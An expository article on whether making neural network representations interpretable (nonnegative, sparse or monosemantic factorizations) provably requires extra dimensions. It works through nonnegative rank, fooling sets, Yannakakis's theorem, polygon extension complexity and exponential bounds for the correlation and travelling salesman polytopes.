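# Does making a representation interpretable provably cost extra dimensions?

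## What does it mean for interpretability to cost dimensions?

Interpretability research tries to describe how a trained neural network works in terms a person can follow. Such a description usually breaks the network's internal state into pieces and puts a condition on them, such as that the pieces may only add to one another or that only a few may be in use at a time. The condition rules out some descriptions, and those that remain may all need more pieces. The dimension cost of interpretability is the number of extra pieces that a description needs because of the condition. For some conditions, mathematicians can prove that this cost exists and work out how fast it grows.

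### Tables and the pieces that build them

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or a picture, in layers. Each layer has a fixed number of units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation. The layer's representation of the input is the vector that lists these activations. A layer of 768 neurons gives a vector with 768 entries, or a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A data matrix M collects the vectors for many inputs, with one row for each neuron and one column for each input. A matrix like this can also hold photographs, with a row for each pixel, or documents, with a row for each word in the vocabulary.

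Factorizing M means writing it as a product, M = TU. Each of the r columns of T is a fixed pattern across the neurons. Each column of U holds r weights, which give how much of each pattern goes into one input. M is therefore the sum of r simple tables, each a single pattern repeated at different strengths. When the entries of T and U may be positive or negative, the smallest possible r is the rank of M. When M has no negative entries and T and U may have none either, the smallest r is the nonnegative rank, and each simple table is a part. *Computing Lower Bounds on the Nonnegative Rank via Non-Convex Optimization Solvers* (Baeckelant, Vandaele and Gillis, 2026) gives a family of tables whose rank stays at three while the nonnegative rank keeps growing with the size of the table.

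Suppose two pictures have two pixels each, (2, 1) and (1, 2). The singular value decomposition, the standard factorization when negative numbers are allowed, builds both from the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), up to scaling. The first picture is 1.5 times (1, 1) plus 0.5 times (1, −1), and the second is 1.5 times (1, 1) minus 0.5 times (1, −1). The pattern (1, −1) moves brightness from one pixel to the other, but it isn't a picture itself because brightness can't be negative. A nonnegative factorization can instead use (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the individual pixels, with weights 2 and 1 for the first picture and 1 and 2 for the second. Both factorizations use two patterns, so banning subtraction adds no dimensions in this case.

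The claim that such a ban yields recognizable parts goes back to 1999, when Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung factorized 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, into 49 basis images. Principal component analysis (PCA), a close relative of the singular value decomposition, produced basis images that covered the whole face, with positive and negative regions and often no obvious meaning. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) produced small local images of mouths, noses and other facial parts in various positions. PCA "uses cancellations to generate variability" (Lee and Seung, 2001). Without cancellation, no basis image can remove what another has added. A basis image of a complete face would add its nose to every face that used it, so useful basis images tend to show only small parts. Applied to an encyclopedia, NMF represented the article on the United States Constitution by combining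 one group of words containing "supreme" and "court" with another containing "president" and "congress".

Making the pieces readable has drawbacks even without extra dimensions. PCA gives the smallest total squared error of any factorization of a given rank, according to *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025), and an algorithm can find that optimum efficiently. NMF gives up this optimality, and its algorithms generally reach only a local minimum of the error.

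### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network's activations encode, such as "mentions a cat". A common working hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, which is the main reason that examining neurons one at a time explains little about the network.

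One explanation for them is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, along directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The simplest version needs only one dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take two on-or-off features and store only their difference, a single number h. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second, so a decoder that uses the sign of h is wrong only when both features are on, which makes h zero. If each feature is on independently with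 probability p, that happens with probability p², which is tiny for rare features.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition is present. Shi and colleagues point out that one can store two features at right angles in two neurons and then rotate both features by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features are still at right angles and no information is lost. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, though a widely held one, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

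A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network used to undo superposition. Researchers train it to rebuild another network's activations from a few vectors, called atoms, out of a long list called the dictionary. The SAE's encoder takes an activation vector and computes one weight per atom, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the weighted atoms. Training improves the accuracy of the rebuilt activations while limiting the number of nonzero weights, either through a penalty or by keeping only the k largest. A list with at most k nonzero entries is called k-sparse. The dictionary normally has several times as many atoms as the layer has neurons, and researchers hope that each atom will be monosemantic, unlike the neurons.

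One reason to impose some condition is that a factorization is never unique without one. Mixing the columns of T and applying the inverse mixing to U leaves the product unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rotation, which can preserve the reconstruction error exactly while the individual coordinates lose any stable meaning. If every mixture describes the data equally well, the data give no reason to interpret any one of them as a concept.

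The theorems on dimension cost use four conditions as stand-ins for "interpretable":

- all parts and weights are nonnegative, so that a whole is the plain sum of its parts;
- at most k atoms are active on any one input, so that a reader has a short list to go through;
- each unit stands for one concept;
- a linear readout, meaning one weighted sum of the activations, recovers the value of each feature.

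They are easy to confuse. A typical SAE has nonnegative weights, few of them active, but its atoms may contain negative entries, so two active atoms can still cancel on some neuron. Classical NMF does not apply to activations with negative entries, and Barez and colleagues note that work on neural networks has mostly used a relaxed version that restricts only the weights. Linear readout also requires more than features having directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a layer can store features as directions even when no weighted sum recovers them accurately. In the one-line example above, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

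### Three things that "size" can mean

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop an analogy between a dictionary of features and the vocabulary of a language. A language has some total number of words, and describing any one situation takes some number of them. Suppose someone sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning and coins the word "sidewalktree". They can now describe the scene in one word and drop "tree" and "sidewalk" from the vocabulary. But describing a tree on its own then takes a clumsy phrase such as "sidewalktree, nosidewalk". Shrinking the vocabulary can thus make some descriptions longer, and a language can often shorten its descriptions by adding words.

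The total number of atoms and the number active at once therefore need to be counted separately. So does the number of bits needed to write down one state. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives figures for a published SAE trained on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Cost | Raw activations | Sparse autoencoder |
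|---|---|---|
| Total dimensions | 768 | 25,000 |
| Active at once | up to 768 | about 65 |
| Bits per token | 5,376 | 1,405 |

At 7 bits per number, the raw vector takes 7 × 768 = 5,376 bits. The SAE transmits only 65 numbers, but each also needs a label of log₂ 25,000 ≈ 14.6 bits to identify its atom, so the total is 65 × 21.6 ≈ 1,405 bits. This overstates the SAE's total, since the order of the active atoms carries no information. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) instead counts the possible sets of active atoms, using the logarithm of a binomial coefficient, which reduces the labels from about 950 bits to about 650. The comparison favours the SAE in one respect, because its reconstruction captures 93% of the variance, while the raw activations are exact.

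So the SAE has more than thirty times as many dimensions as the layer but takes about a quarter of the bits, and whether it is "bigger" depends on which row of the table we compare. The literature doesn't use consistent terms for these quantities. Peng and colleagues use "description length" for the largest number of atoms active at once, while Ayonrinde and colleagues use it for bits. Shi and colleagues list seven distinct quantities that researchers call capacity. The cost in the title question is total dimensions, the first row. A proof that this number must rise would not by itself show whether the other two rise.

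### What a proof of cost compares

Interpretability requires extra dimensions if the smallest description that meets the interpretability condition is larger than the smallest description of any kind, for the same data and accuracy. The first can never be smaller than the second, because every description that meets the condition is also a candidate for the second. A proof must show that the first is strictly larger, and by how much.

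In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) make this kind of comparison for the average number of active units. Their "premium" is the fewest an SAE can use at a given accuracy when its atoms must be monosemantic, minus the fewest when they need not be. The premium can be large when a narrow SAE has to describe concepts that often occur together, and it is zero for other data.

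Finding a small description proves only an upper bound. If someone exhibits a nonnegative factorization with ten parts, the nonnegative rank is at most ten. A lower bound requires a proof that no factorization with fewer parts exists, which is much stronger than a report that nobody has found one. Mathematicians often state such bounds in a notation that ignores constant factors. For large problems, a quantity is O(f) if it is at most some fixed multiple of the formula f, Ω(f) if it is at least some fixed multiple of f, and Θ(f) if both hold. Garg and colleagues, for example, prove that O(k² log m) neurons suffice for linear readout of m features with at most k active, and that Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) are necessary. The two formulas nearly match, so the growth rate is almost settled, but the notation leaves out the fixed multiples, so it can't by itself give a number for a particular layer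 of 768 neurons.

Many of the most striking theorems have the form "for every size there is a table that needs this many parts". They prove only that some tables need the extra dimensions, and it is often hard to tell whether a particular table does. Its rank is easy to compute, but computing its nonnegative rank is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large tables. Baeckelant and colleagues explain that in practice one finds an explicit factorization, which gives an upper bound on the nonnegative rank, and a certified lower bound.

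The same distinction can even change how fast the required number of dimensions grows. The bounds of Garg and colleagues apply when one readout must work for every possible combination of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that O(k log m) dimensions suffice if the readout only has to succeed with high probability on a fixed combination. A network that rarely encounters the worst combination may never need the extra dimensions required to handle it.

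### Do these conditions capture understanding?

One objection is that people want to understand the network, and nonnegativity and sparsity are only proxies for that. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that researchers use sparsity "as a proxy for interpretability", partly because human ratings are too slow to collect and impossible to train on directly. The word "feature" has no agreed definition either. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron", which they admit is slightly circular.

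Some evidence supports the proxies. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) reports a comparison of k-means clustering, PCA and NMF on image networks in which NMF gave the most interpretable concepts. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) found that two standard kinds of SAE tended to score as less interpretable with 128 active atoms than with 32. But the correlation is loose. In the same experiment, an SAE trained with a different method scored almost equally well at both settings. Lee and Seung never claimed that nonnegativity was enough, and expected it to fail on, for example, pictures of objects from very different viewpoints. According to Mencattini and colleagues, SAEs that do best on sparsity and accuracy are routinely polysemantic. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that SAE research by the AI company Anthropic acknowledges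 a sharp distinction between extracted features and human concepts, yet relies on the two matching.

A theorem about interpretability needs a definition of it, and its conclusion applies only as far as that definition does. The proxies used as definitions can fail in two ways, and only one undermines a lower bound. If a condition is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, some descriptions satisfy it and remain unreadable. Every readable description still satisfies it, though, and so is at least as large as the theorem requires. The polysemantic SAEs are an example of this harmless failure. If the condition is not necessary, a readable description may violate it, and the bound then does not apply to that description.

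Of the two requirements, nonnegativity seems harder to justify, because people can follow some subtractions easily. Elhage and colleagues cite the best-known example of meaning in a network's vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A theorem about nonnegative parts doesn't establish how many extra dimensions an explanation of that kind would need. Some limit on the number of active pieces is harder to do without, since nobody can keep thousands of them in mind at once, although the exact limit is unknown.

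## How can data of rank three need more than three nonnegative parts?

The nonnegative rank of a matrix M is the fewest parts in a factorization M = TU without negative entries. It is at least the rank, and it can't exceed the number of rows or the number of columns, because each row (or each column) can serve as its own part. The two-pixel pictures above had rank two, and a nonnegative matrix of rank one or two always has a nonnegative rank equal to its rank, as Gillis and Glineur (2010) note in *On the Geometric Interpretation of the Nonnegative Rank*. The nonnegative rank can exceed the rank only when the rank is at least three and the matrix has at least four rows and four columns.

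### A small table that needs four parts

*On the nonnegative rank of positive operators* (2026) credits Robbins with an example of that smallest size. The following table also has rank three and nonnegative rank four.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Rows 1 and 4 add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do rows 2 and 3. Row 4 is therefore row 2 plus row 3 minus row 1, so three patterns are enough if subtraction is allowed. None of the first three rows is a combination of the other two, so two patterns are not enough and the rank is exactly three.

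The table has a 1 at (row 1, column 2), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 3), so at least one part must be positive at each of these entries. A part is one column pattern multiplied by one row of weights, so one that was positive at both (1, 2) and (2, 1) would use rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 2, and would also be positive at (2, 2). But the table has a zero there, and without subtraction no other part can cancel the positive value.

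The other five pairs fail in the same way. A part that covered (1, 2) and (3, 4) would be positive at (1, 4), where the table has a zero. For the remaining pairs, the zeros are at (1, 3), (2, 4), (4, 1) and (3, 3). The four chosen entries therefore belong to four different parts, and the nonnegative rank is four. Mathematicians call a set of entries a fooling set when no two of them can share a part, and the size of such a set is always a lower bound on the nonnegative rank.

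### Fitting a polygon between two polygons

We can also see this geometrically if we scale every column of M so that its entries sum to one, which does not change the nonnegative rank, and treat the columns as points. If we scale the patterns in T in the same way, the weights for each column also sum to one. Every data point is then a weighted average of the r patterns, so the patterns are the corners of a shape that contains all the data. Since the patterns have no negative entries, this shape must also stay inside the region of nonnegative vectors.

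After the scaling, data of rank three lie in a plane. The smallest convex shape around the data is a polygon in that plane, and the part of the plane where no entry is negative is a larger polygon around it. A factorization into three parts is a triangle that contains the inner polygon and stays inside the outer one, so the data need more than three parts when no such triangle fits. *Geometry of low nonnegative rank matrix completion* (2026) states the general rule that a matrix of rank r has nonnegative rank r exactly when a simplex (a triangle at rank three, a tetrahedron at rank four) fits between the two shapes. At rank two both shapes are line segments, and the two ends of the inner one can serve as the parts, so two parts are always enough.

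In the 4×4 table, every column has the form (x, y, 1 − y, 1 − x), where x and y are 0 or 1, so the four columns are the corners of a unit square. A column of this form has no negative entries exactly when x and y lie between 0 and 1, which is the same square. The inner and outer polygons therefore coincide, and no triangle can both contain a square and fit inside it.

With more than three parts, the patterns can lie outside the plane of the data. Gillis and Glineur define a restricted nonnegative rank, which requires the patterns to lie in that plane. The restricted rank is easier to analyse, but it can be larger than the true nonnegative rank, because using patterns outside the plane sometimes reduces the number of parts needed.

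### Yannakakis's theorem

The square is the simplest case of a link between nonnegative factorizations and the theory of optimization. A polytope is a bounded solid with flat sides, in any number of dimensions, and its flat sides are its facets. (The facets of a polygon are its edges.) Each facet i comes from an inequality aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ that holds for every point x of the polytope. The slack of a corner vⱼ is the amount by which it satisfies the inequality,

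Sᵢⱼ = bᵢ − aᵢ·vⱼ,

and if aᵢ has length one, this is the corner's distance from the facet. The slack matrix has one row for each facet and one column for each corner. The table above is the slack matrix of the unit square.

The slack Sᵢⱼ is the product of a row (bᵢ, −aᵢ) and a column (1, vⱼ), each with one more entry than the polytope has dimensions. The rank of the slack matrix is therefore at most the dimension plus one, and it always reaches that bound. So every polygon has a slack matrix of rank three, regardless of how many sides it has.

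A polytope with many facets can be the projection of a higher-dimensional polytope with fewer facets. For example, a regular octagon has eight sides but is the projection of a distorted cube, which has six faces. The extension complexity of a polytope is the smallest number of facets of any polytope that projects onto it. It matters in linear programming, which maximizes a linear function over a polytope, because the work grows with the number of inequalities, one for each facet. Using a polytope with fewer facets that projects onto the original gives a smaller problem with the same answer.

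In 1991 Mihalis Yannakakis showed that this geometric quantity is essentially a nonnegative rank. *Combinatorial Bounds on Nonnegative Rank and Extended Formulations* (Fiorini, Kaibel and colleagues, 2011) proves the exact modern form of the theorem, that the extension complexity of a polytope equals the nonnegative rank of its slack matrix.

To go from a factorization to a polytope, suppose that S = TU with r parts. Write the polytope P as Ax ≤ b, and consider all pairs (x, y) that satisfy b − Ax = Ty and y ≥ 0. These pairs form a polytope with at most r facets, because y has r entries and each gives one inequality, while the equations add no facets and only eliminate variables. Dropping y projects this polytope onto P. For any pair, Ty has no negative entries, so x satisfies Ax ≤ b and lies in P. Conversely, each corner vⱼ of P forms a valid pair with column j of U, so the projection contains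 every corner and, by convexity, all of P.

To go from a polytope to a factorization, suppose that Q has r facets and projects onto P. The projection of every point of Q satisfies every facet inequality of P, so each of these inequalities gives one that holds on Q. By Farkas's lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, any inequality that holds on Q is a combination of Q's facet inequalities with nonnegative multipliers. Row i of T contains the multipliers for facet i of P. For each corner vⱼ of P, we choose a point of Q that projects onto it, and column j of U contains that point's slacks from the r facets of Q. The product TU is the slack matrix of P, and neither factor has a negative entry.

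### Five facets for a hexagon

The regular hexagon is an example of the theorem. After scaling, one row of its slack matrix is 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, and the other five rows are cyclic shifts of it. The matrix has rank three and nonnegative rank five. *Extension complexity of low-dimensional polytopes* (Kwan, Sauermann and Zhao, 2020) illustrates this with a picture of a five-sided solid whose shadow is the hexagon.

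We can write down such a solid explicitly. Stretch the hexagon so that its corners are at (2, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−2, 0), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), which does not affect the extension complexity. Lift the corners (2, 0) and (−2, 0) to height z = 1 and leave the other four on the ground. The solid with these six corners looks like a tent with a square floor and a ridge that sticks out beyond the floor at both ends. It has five facets:

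- the floor, z ≥ 0;
- two sloping roofs, 1 − y − z ≥ 0 and 1 + y − z ≥ 0;
- two triangular ends that lean outwards, 1 + z − x ≥ 0 and 1 + z + x ≥ 0.

Its outline from directly above is the hexagon. Each of the hexagon's six inequalities is the sum of two of these five, and the extra variable z cancels in each sum.

| Side of the hexagon | As a sum of two facets of the solid |
|---|---|
| 1 − y | z + (1 − y − z) |
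| 1 + y | z + (1 + y − z) |
| 2 − x − y | (1 + z − x) + (1 − y − z) |
| 2 − x + y | (1 + z − x) + (1 + y − z) |
| 2 + x − y | (1 + z + x) + (1 − y − z) |
| 2 + x + y | (1 + z + x) + (1 + y − z) |

This is the nonnegative factorization, with one part for each facet of the solid. For example, the corner (−2, 0) sits at height 1, and its slacks from the five facets, in the order listed, are 1, 0, 0, 4 and 0. Its slack from the side 2 − x − y is 4, the sum of the 4 from one triangular end and the 0 from one roof.

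Four parts are not enough for the hexagon. A polytope with four facets is a quadrilateral or a tetrahedron, so its shadow has at most four corners, and the hexagon has six. Fooling sets can't prove this, because the largest one in the hexagon's matrix has four entries, which only shows that at least four parts are needed. Allowing corners outside the plane of the data reduces the number of parts needed. Within the plane, the inner and outer polygons are both the hexagon itself, so the restricted nonnegative rank is six.

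### The same rank at very different prices

Kwan and colleagues show that the largest nonnegative rank of any nonnegative matrix with at most n columns and rank at most three equals the largest extension complexity of any polygon with at most n sides. A bound that holds for all polygons therefore also holds for all data of rank three. The known results differ widely between kinds of polygon.

| Polygon with n corners | Parts needed for its slack matrix |
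|---|---|
| Regular | O(log n) |
| Corners at n random points on a circle | Θ(√n), with probability approaching one |
| Any polygon with all its corners on a circle | at most 24√n |
| Any polygon | O(n^(2/3)) |

The first bound comes from 2001 work by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. Kwan and colleagues proved the next two, and Yaroslav Shitov proved the last.

Regular polygons have low extension complexity because they can be folded in half repeatedly. *Extended Formulations in Combinatorial Optimization* (Kaibel, 2011) describes reflections as one source of the logarithmic bound. We can draw a mirror line through the centre of a regular 16-gon with eight corners on each side, and keep one half. A point belongs to the full polygon exactly when some point of that half sits at the same position along the mirror and at least as far from it. If d is the first point's distance from the mirror, negative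 on the far side, and t is the second point's distance, this condition is the two inequalities t ≥ d and t ≥ −d. The half is symmetric too, so we can fold it again, from eight corners to four, then two, then one. The four folds use eight inequalities in total, which is the exact extension complexity of the regular 16-gon.

In general this gives at most 2⌈log₂ n⌉ parts, as Fiorini, Rothvoß and Tiwary (2011) prove in *Extended formulations for polygons*. Vandaele, Gillis and Glineur (2015), in *On the Linear Extension Complexity of Regular n-gons*, lower this bound by one for some values of n and conjecture that the resulting bound is exact.

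No polygon can do much better. Each face of a polytope (a corner, an edge and so on) is an intersection of some of its facets, so a polytope with r facets has at most 2ʳ faces. A polygon with n corners has 2n + 2 faces, counting the whole polygon and the empty set, and each must come from a different face of the solid above it. The solid therefore needs at least log₂(2n + 2) facets, as a general argument in Kaibel's article implies.

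A typical polygon needs far more parts than a regular one, because it has no symmetry to exploit. The corners of an n-gon have 2n coordinates, which we can choose almost independently. A polytope with r facets has fewer than r dimensions, so on the order of r² numbers describe it and its projection. If r² is much smaller than n, that is too few numbers to produce every n-gon. *Extension complexity of polytopes with few vertices or facets* (2016) uses this kind of count to prove that a generic n-gon, one whose corners satisfy no special relations, needs at least 2√(2n − 2) − 1 parts. For n = 1,048,576, a regular polygon needs at most 40 parts and a generic one needs at least 2,896, even though both matrices have rank three.

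The difference appears at n = 6, where the formula gives 5.3, which rounds up to six parts. In the tent, the planes of the floor and the two roofs cross in three parallel lines, which are the ridge and two edges of the floor. Any solid with five facets and six corners has three such lines, which are either parallel or meet in a point. So a hexagon is the shadow of such a solid only if one of its long diagonals and the two sides that do not touch it are parallel or would meet in a point when extended. Moving one corner of the regular hexagon slightly, in almost any direction, is enough to ensure that none of the three long diagonals meets this condition. The nonnegative rank then rises from five to six while the rank stays at three, because rank depends only on the dimension of the space that contains the data, and nonnegative rank also depends on where in that space the data lie.

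*Polygons as sections of higher-dimensional polytopes* (2014) shows that every heptagon needs only six parts. Many researchers had long expected the worst case to be much worse. The result disproves a conjecture, described by Kwan and colleagues, that for every n some n-gon needs n parts. They also report that a paper that would have implied the conjecture contained a fatal mistake.

Shitov (2014) then proved in *Sublinear extensions of polygons* that the number of parts needed for the worst n-gon grows more slowly than n. One step of the proof shows that fewer than 17√n parts are enough for a special class of polygons. Shitov divides the n sides into about √n consecutive groups and compares each group with the corners outside it. After some preparation, eight parts are enough for each comparison, however many corners there are. The entries between a group and its own corners, where the zeros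 of the slack matrix lie, are harder to handle. About √n further parts, each running through all the groups, cover most of these entries.

Not every polygon belongs to that class, and the later O(n^(2/3)) bound is the best known for all polygons. *On the nonnegative rank of positive operators* gives it as 147n^(2/3), which is smaller than the trivial bound n only when n exceeds about 3.2 million, so it doesn't help with tables of ordinary size. Whether O(√n) parts always suffice is still open, although *Two Linear Programs are Better than One* (Black, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves the matching statement for differences of two linear programs. Higher ranks allow much larger gaps, some of them exponential.

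Data of rank three can need more than three nonnegative parts even when the original data contain no polygons. Take n evenly spaced points on a line and record the squared distance (i − j)² between each pair. Since (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j², the table is a sum of three patterns, one of them with a minus sign. Now let Aⱼ be the set of parts that have positive weight in column j of a nonnegative factorization. If Aᵢ were contained in Aⱼ for two different columns, some part in Aᵢ would be positive in row j, because the distance between points i and j is not zero. That part would also belong to Aⱼ, so the distance from point j to itself would be positive, which is impossible. So none of the n sets contains another. Sperner's theorem limits the number of such sets that r parts allow, to 10 when r is 5 and 20 when r is 6, so the number of parts must keep growing with n. For 16 points, the minimum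 is exactly eight parts.

### Why exact values are hard to find

Establishing that last value, in 2026, took a computer about six days. Even deciding whether a table's nonnegative rank equals its rank is NP-hard, and Baeckelant and colleagues note that computing the nonnegative rank remains NP-hard for tables of zeros and ones. For a fixed number of parts r, there is an algorithm that runs on an m×n table in time (mn) raised to a power of order r², but they know of no practical implementation. When the rank is three, however, Gillis and Glineur show that one can quickly decide whether three parts suffice by looking for a triangle between the two polygons.

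Most certified lower bounds use the pattern of zeros. The positive entries of a single part form a rectangle, meaning a set of rows crossed with a set of columns. The nonnegative rank of a table is therefore at least the number of rectangles needed to cover all its positive entries without including a zero. For the regular 20-gon, this lower bound is only seven.

Engel, Kalinowski and Schymura (2026), in *Computing Lower Bounds on the Non-negative Rank via SAT Solvers*, use a refinement that also considers the sizes of the entries. Suppose that, in two chosen rows and two chosen columns, the product of the two entries on one diagonal is larger than the product on the other. Within a single part the two products are equal, so at least two parts must touch the larger diagonal. Engel and colleagues wrote these conditions as a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that decides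 whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies it. For the regular polygons with 17 to 20 corners, the solver proved that no suitable covering with eight rectangles exists. Constructions with nine parts were already known, so nine is the minimum. The smallest open case is now the regular 25-gon, which needs nine or ten parts.

Baeckelant and colleagues computed a different bound that uses the sizes of the entries, and their calculation for the regular 14-gon took almost four days on a laptop processor. They also used other bounds and explicit factorizations to find the exact number of parts needed for some solids in higher dimensions. The dodecahedron, with 12 facets and a slack matrix of rank four, needs nine parts. The 24-cell, a four-dimensional polytope with 24 facets and a slack matrix of rank five, needs twelve.

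These tables have a few dozen rows at most, while a table of activations can have hundreds of rows and millions of columns. Tables without zeros are a further difficulty. A single rectangle covers such a table, and its largest fooling set has one entry, so neither method can show that it needs more than one part. The refined covering does little better. Engel and colleagues give a 3×3 table without zeros, of rank three, for which their bound is only two.

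## How large can the gap between rank and nonnegative rank become?

At rank three, the nonnegative rank can grow without limit, but no faster than the two-thirds power of the number of columns. If the rank can grow slowly with the size of the table, the gap can be exponential. In the standard example, the rank grows like n² while the nonnegative rank grows at least as fast as 1.5ⁿ.

### A table of overlapping subsets

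Take n items and list all 2ⁿ subsets of them. The table has one row for each subset a and one column for each subset b, and each entry depends only on how many items the two subsets share:

M(a, b) = (1 − |a ∩ b|)².

The entry is 1 if the subsets share nothing, 0 if they share exactly one item, 1 if they share two, 4 if they share three, and so on. For two items the table looks like this:

| | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} |
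|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find the rank, let aᵢ be 1 if a contains item i and 0 otherwise, and define bᵢ in the same way. The number of shared items is the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ. Multiplying out the square, and using the fact that 0 and 1 are their own squares, gives

M(a, b) = 1 − Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ + 2 Σ_{i<j} (aᵢaⱼ)(bᵢbⱼ).

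Each term is a pattern over the rows multiplied by a list of weights over the columns. There is one constant term, n terms for single items and n(n − 1)/2 terms for pairs of items, so the rank is at most 1 + n(n + 1)/2. (It equals this number when n is at least two, because the patterns are linearly independent.)

Only the n single-item terms have a minus sign. Adding them back to M leaves a sum of 1 + n(n − 1)/2 nonnegative parts, so M is the difference between two tables that each need few nonnegative parts. Writing M itself as a sum of such parts takes exponentially many.

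### How much one part can cover

As with the regular polygons, the nonnegative rank of M is at least the number of zero-free rectangles needed to cover all its positive entries. One way to estimate this rectangle-covering bound is to show that every zero-free rectangle is small.

In *A Short Proof that the Extension Complexity of the Correlation Polytope Grows Exponentially*, Kaibel and Weltge (2013) find a lower bound on the number of rectangles by counting only the entries where a and b are disjoint. There are 3ⁿ of these entries, because each of the n items can belong to a, to b or to neither. They show that a zero-free rectangle contains at most 2ⁿ of them, so covering them all takes at least 3ⁿ/2ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ rectangles.

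Let R be the collection of disjoint pairs (a, b) in some zero-free rectangle. If (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both in R, the rectangle also contains the entry (a, b′), so a and b′ can't share exactly one item. Call any collection of disjoint pairs with this property valid. With no items, the only pair is (∅, ∅), so a valid collection has at most one member. We need to show that each additional item at most doubles the maximum size of a valid collection.

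1. Form two groups from the pairs in R. The group R₁ contains the pairs where a contains item n, and also those where neither subset contains n and (a ∪ {n}, b) is not in R. The group R₂ contains the pairs where b contains item n, and also those where neither subset contains n and (a, b ∪ {n}) is not in R.
2. Every pair belongs to at least one group. If some pair belonged to neither, R would have to include both (a ∪ {n}, b) and (a, b ∪ {n}). But a ∪ {n} and b ∪ {n} share exactly one item, n, and a valid collection doesn't allow that.
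3. Delete item n from every pair in R₁. None of the subsets b in this group contains n, so the deletion changes no overlap and the collection stays valid. It also makes no two pairs equal, because R₁ never includes both (a, b) and (a ∪ {n}, b). So R₁ is no larger than the largest valid collection for n − 1 items.
4. The same argument applies to R₂ with a and b exchanged. R therefore has at most twice as many members as the largest valid collection for n − 1 items.

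Starting from one and doubling n times gives a limit of 2ⁿ pairs, which some rectangles reach. For example, if we split the items into two groups and pair every subset a of the first with every subset b of the second, we get 2ⁿ pairs, and a and b are disjoint in each.

| Items n | Rows (and columns) | Rank at most | Parts at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 58 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | about 3,300 |
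| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 821 | about 11 million |

At n = 10 the bound exceeds the rank for the first time, and only just.

Covering arguments can't prove much more than this. Sergeev's *Upper bounds for the monotone rank of the unique disjointness matrix* (2026) shows that 1.5ⁿ rectangles, times a fixed power of n, are enough to cover all the disjoint pairs. The other positive entries, where the subsets share at least two items, need only n(n − 1)/2 more rectangles, one for each pair of items the subsets might share. Small cases had suggested a higher number, because an older construction with about 1.73ⁿ rectangles is, as Sergeev notes, optimal for up to six items. The nonnegative rank of M could still be anywhere between 1.5ⁿ and 2ⁿ, but a substantially better lower bound would have to use the sizes of the entries as well as the positions of the zeros.

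### Linear programs for the travelling salesman

Interest in this table came from optimization. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Attempts in 1986 and 1987 to solve it with a linear program of moderate size would, if successful, have proved that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The proposed program was too complicated to refute directly, so Yannakakis instead proved that every symmetric program for the problem, meaning one that treats all cities alike, has exponential size. Whether an asymmetric program could be small remained open for about twenty years.

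Fiorini, Massar and colleagues (2015) proved that it could not in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Polytopes in Combinatorial Optimization*. Their proof uses the correlation polytope, which has one corner for each subset b of n items. The corner is an n×n table with a 1 at position (i, j) when b contains both i and j. The entry M(a, b) is a linear function of this corner, because the formula above uses only the products bᵢbⱼ and the diagonal entries bᵢ. Since M(a, b) is a square, it is never negative, so each subset a gives a valid inequality for the polytope, and M(a, b) is the slack of corner b. M is therefore part of a slack matrix, and by Yannakakis's theorem the extension complexity of the correlation polytope is at least the nonnegative rank of M.

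The bound carries over to other polytopes. If some face of a polytope A projects onto a polytope B, then the extension complexity of A is at least that of B. The cut polytope, which describes the ways to divide a network's nodes into two groups, is the correlation polytope in different coordinates. Fiorini, Massar and colleagues encode the correlation polytope for n items in a travelling salesman problem with on the order of n² cities, so the travelling salesman polytope for N cities has extension complexity at least 2^Ω(√N). The proofs do not assume that P ≠ NP.

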